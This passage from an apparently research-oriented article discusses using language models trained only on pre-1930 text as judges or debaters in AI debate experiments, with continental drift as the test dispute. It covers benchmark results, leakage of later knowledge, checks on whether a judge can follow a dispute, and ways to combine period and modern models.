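A tester should look for leaks about the dispute itself. For a debate about continental drift, this means searching the judge's training data for "plate tectonics", "sea-floor spreading" and the names of geologists active in the 1960s. It matters little whether the judge knows about the United Nations. As Liu's audit suggests, the search terms should differ from those the developers used in their filter. The tester can also ask the judge what moves the continents, but a wrong answer wouldn't prove that it had read nothing on the subject.

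### What the models can do

Luo and colleagues compared time-locked models with two modern ones on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
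| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL both score only about three points better than guessing on the hard science questions. Luo and colleagues still take TypewriterLM's score as a sign of real reasoning ability, because it roughly matches GPT-2 XL's. Talkie scores higher, but a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters does far better.

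Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some HellaSwag questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54.0%, barely ahead of talkie's 52.3%. A tester should therefore write a debate for a period judge (a time-locked model acting as judge) in period prose. But wording doesn't explain everything. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did about as well as its modern twin on language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

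*Chronologic* has questions from period sources, including textbook problems that require the model to draw a conclusion from given information. On its questions of knowledge and inference, the results depend greatly on how the model has to answer:

| Model | Choosing by probability | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, before instruction training | 44.0% | 20.3% |
| talkie-1930, after instruction training | 25.1% | 22.6% |
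| talkie's modern twin | 34.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 96.1% |

For the first column, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to a correct answer and several wrong ones. Talkie scored almost ten points higher than its modern twin, but only before its instruction training. When Talkie had to write an answer, it was right about a fifth of the time.

To use talkie as a judge, the tester could give the untuned version the transcript and compare the probabilities of two sentences, such as "The continents have moved" and "The continents have stayed in place", instead of asking for a verdict. Those probabilities also depend on how natural each sentence sounds, so the tester should try several wordings and subtract the probabilities that the model assigns to each sentence without the transcript.

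A fluent verdict from a judge model trained only on period text would be poor evidence that it had understood the debate. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that explained Bitcoin in terms of ancient rules for ritual jade. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes and then discussed filial piety. Both answers were grammatically faultless. A period judge could praise the winning side's reasoning just as fluently without having followed it.

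Length is another constraint. According to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a page for a converted copy of the model, talkie can process 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. With three speeches on each side of a debate, each speech could be at most 250 words, and there would be no room for a case file. TypewriterLM can process four times as much text but is the weaker model.

Some evidence suggests that these models can use unfamiliar ideas. Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few examples of computer programs, which nobody had written in 1930, and asked it for new ones. In its best result, it turned a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forwards into one that decoded it, by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its successes were single lines or small changes to the examples. Deciding whether Schuchert's 1,200-mile gap outweighs matching fossils on two continents requires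 much more than that.

### Checking whether the judge can follow a dispute

If the judge can't follow the arguments, its verdicts are weak evidence about whether debate works. Suppose debate would raise a competent judge's accuracy from 55% to 70%, but a weak judge follows only one debate in five and otherwise answers as it would have without one. The weak judge's accuracy would rise only to 58%. To detect that gain reliably, the tester would need about 4,300 disputes with a debate and another 4,300 without, compared with 160 of each for the competent judge. A smaller test would probably miss the gain, and the tester couldn't tell whether debate doesn't help or the judge couldn't follow it.

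The tester should therefore check the judge before using it. The check could use short invented disputes in period language, each with an answer that follows from the arguments. For example, a surveyor might claim that two coasts fit together, while his opponent shows that the fit leaves a gap elsewhere. The judge should change its verdict when the tester moves the decisive point to the other side, but not when the tester only reorders the speakers or replaces one irrelevant remark with another.

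Judging by the scores above, talkie might pass the simplest of these but would probably fail on anything like the real dispute. In April 2026 its developers were training a larger model, which they hoped to release that summer. They thought more than a trillion tokens of old text might be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be a weak judge by current standards, but it might be enough, since debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters.

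### Mixing period and modern models

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have used a time-locked model as a debater or debate judge, so the following comparison is analysis.

| Arrangement | Leakage removed | Leakage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Period judge, modern debaters | The judge's memory of the outcome | Later evidence in the speeches, and hindsight in the choice of old evidence |
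| Period debaters, modern judge | Later evidence and hindsight in the speeches | The judge's memory of the outcome |
| Period judge and period debaters | Both of the above | Later text that got into the training data |

In all three arrangements, the tester still chooses the case and the documents with knowledge of the outcome.

Pairing a period judge with modern debaters comes closest to the original purpose of debate, because the debaters are far more capable than the judge. It also removes the most damaging leak, the judge's memory of the outcome. But modern debaters can cite later evidence. The debater arguing for continental drift could mention that the magnetic stripes on either side of an Atlantic ridge mirror each other. A modern judge could recognise this as evidence from the 1960s and perhaps discount it, but a period judge couldn't tell it from a real 1920s discovery it hadn't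 read about. The judge might reject the claim as absurd or decide the debate on it. The tester would learn how the judge responds to surprising claims, but not whether debate would have worked in 1926.

This arrangement therefore needs either a check on the date of each claim or a rule that limits speeches to checked quotations from the case file. With either safeguard, the debaters could still use hindsight to choose which old evidence to present, so the measured gain from debate would probably still be somewhat too high.

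Pairing period debaters with a modern judge leaves hindsight in the judge, where it does more harm than in the debaters, so this arrangement makes sense only if the judge doesn't know the outcome for some other reason. For example, human judges could read period models' debates on obscure disputes, and they would not need to be historians. The drawback is that a debater that answers only a fifth of the questions in *Chronologic* correctly would probably leave out good arguments and invent facts, so poor results might reflect the debaters rather than the debate format.

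Evans suggests that time-locked models could pass some tasks to current ones, as long as no later information comes back. In the continental drift debate, a modern model could calculate the size of the gap that opens between Central and South America if Newfoundland touches Ireland, and return only the number. It shouldn't suggest which calculation to do, because that choice could reflect hindsight.

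Using period models in every role minimizes the risk of hindsight leakage, but it also makes the participants weakest. If the debaters and the judge are copies of the same model, the debaters also know nothing that the judge doesn't, and earlier experiments suggest that debate then helps the judge little. A tester could let only the debaters read the case file, as in the experiments with hidden stories, or use talkie for the debaters and a smaller model for the judge.

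A tester could also run debates using talkie and its modern twin, which were trained with roughly equal computing power, in all four combinations of judge and debaters. If the twin is much better than talkie at judging the same speeches on drift, possible reasons include its knowledge of the outcome and its better training data. Having both models judge invented disputes would show how much of the difference to expect from ability alone.

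The debate's as-of date also has to match the judge's training cutoff. Talkie's data run to the end of 1930, four years after the New York meeting, so they may include the 1928 symposium book and Holmes's first proposal about convection. The easiest fix is to move the as-of date to 31 December 1930, when the question was still open. TypewriterLM's data end before Wegener's 1915 book, so they don't contain these later texts, but the case file would have to supply everything geologists had learned since 1913.

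Neither model would be a neutral judge. TypewriterLM's books are mostly from an American library, and talkie's training data may include work by the American geologists who rejected continental drift. If that work biased talkie against Wegener, the bias would reflect a belief of the period, and a fair test should keep it. But a well-informed period judge could then reach the wrong verdict after a good debate, so a single case can't show whether debate works.

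A tester who needs many cases and a better judge could use newer disputes. Kocur mentions ChronoGPT, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Other researchers built it to avoid leakage in financial forecasts. Text from those years is plentiful, needs no scanning and usually has a reliable date. A model trained only on text up to 2005 could judge whether Neanderthals had children with the ancestors of people living today, a question that was open until researchers published a Neanderthal genome in 2010. The largest models of this kind that Luo and colleagues list have only 4 billion parameters, so they would have to pass the same exam first.
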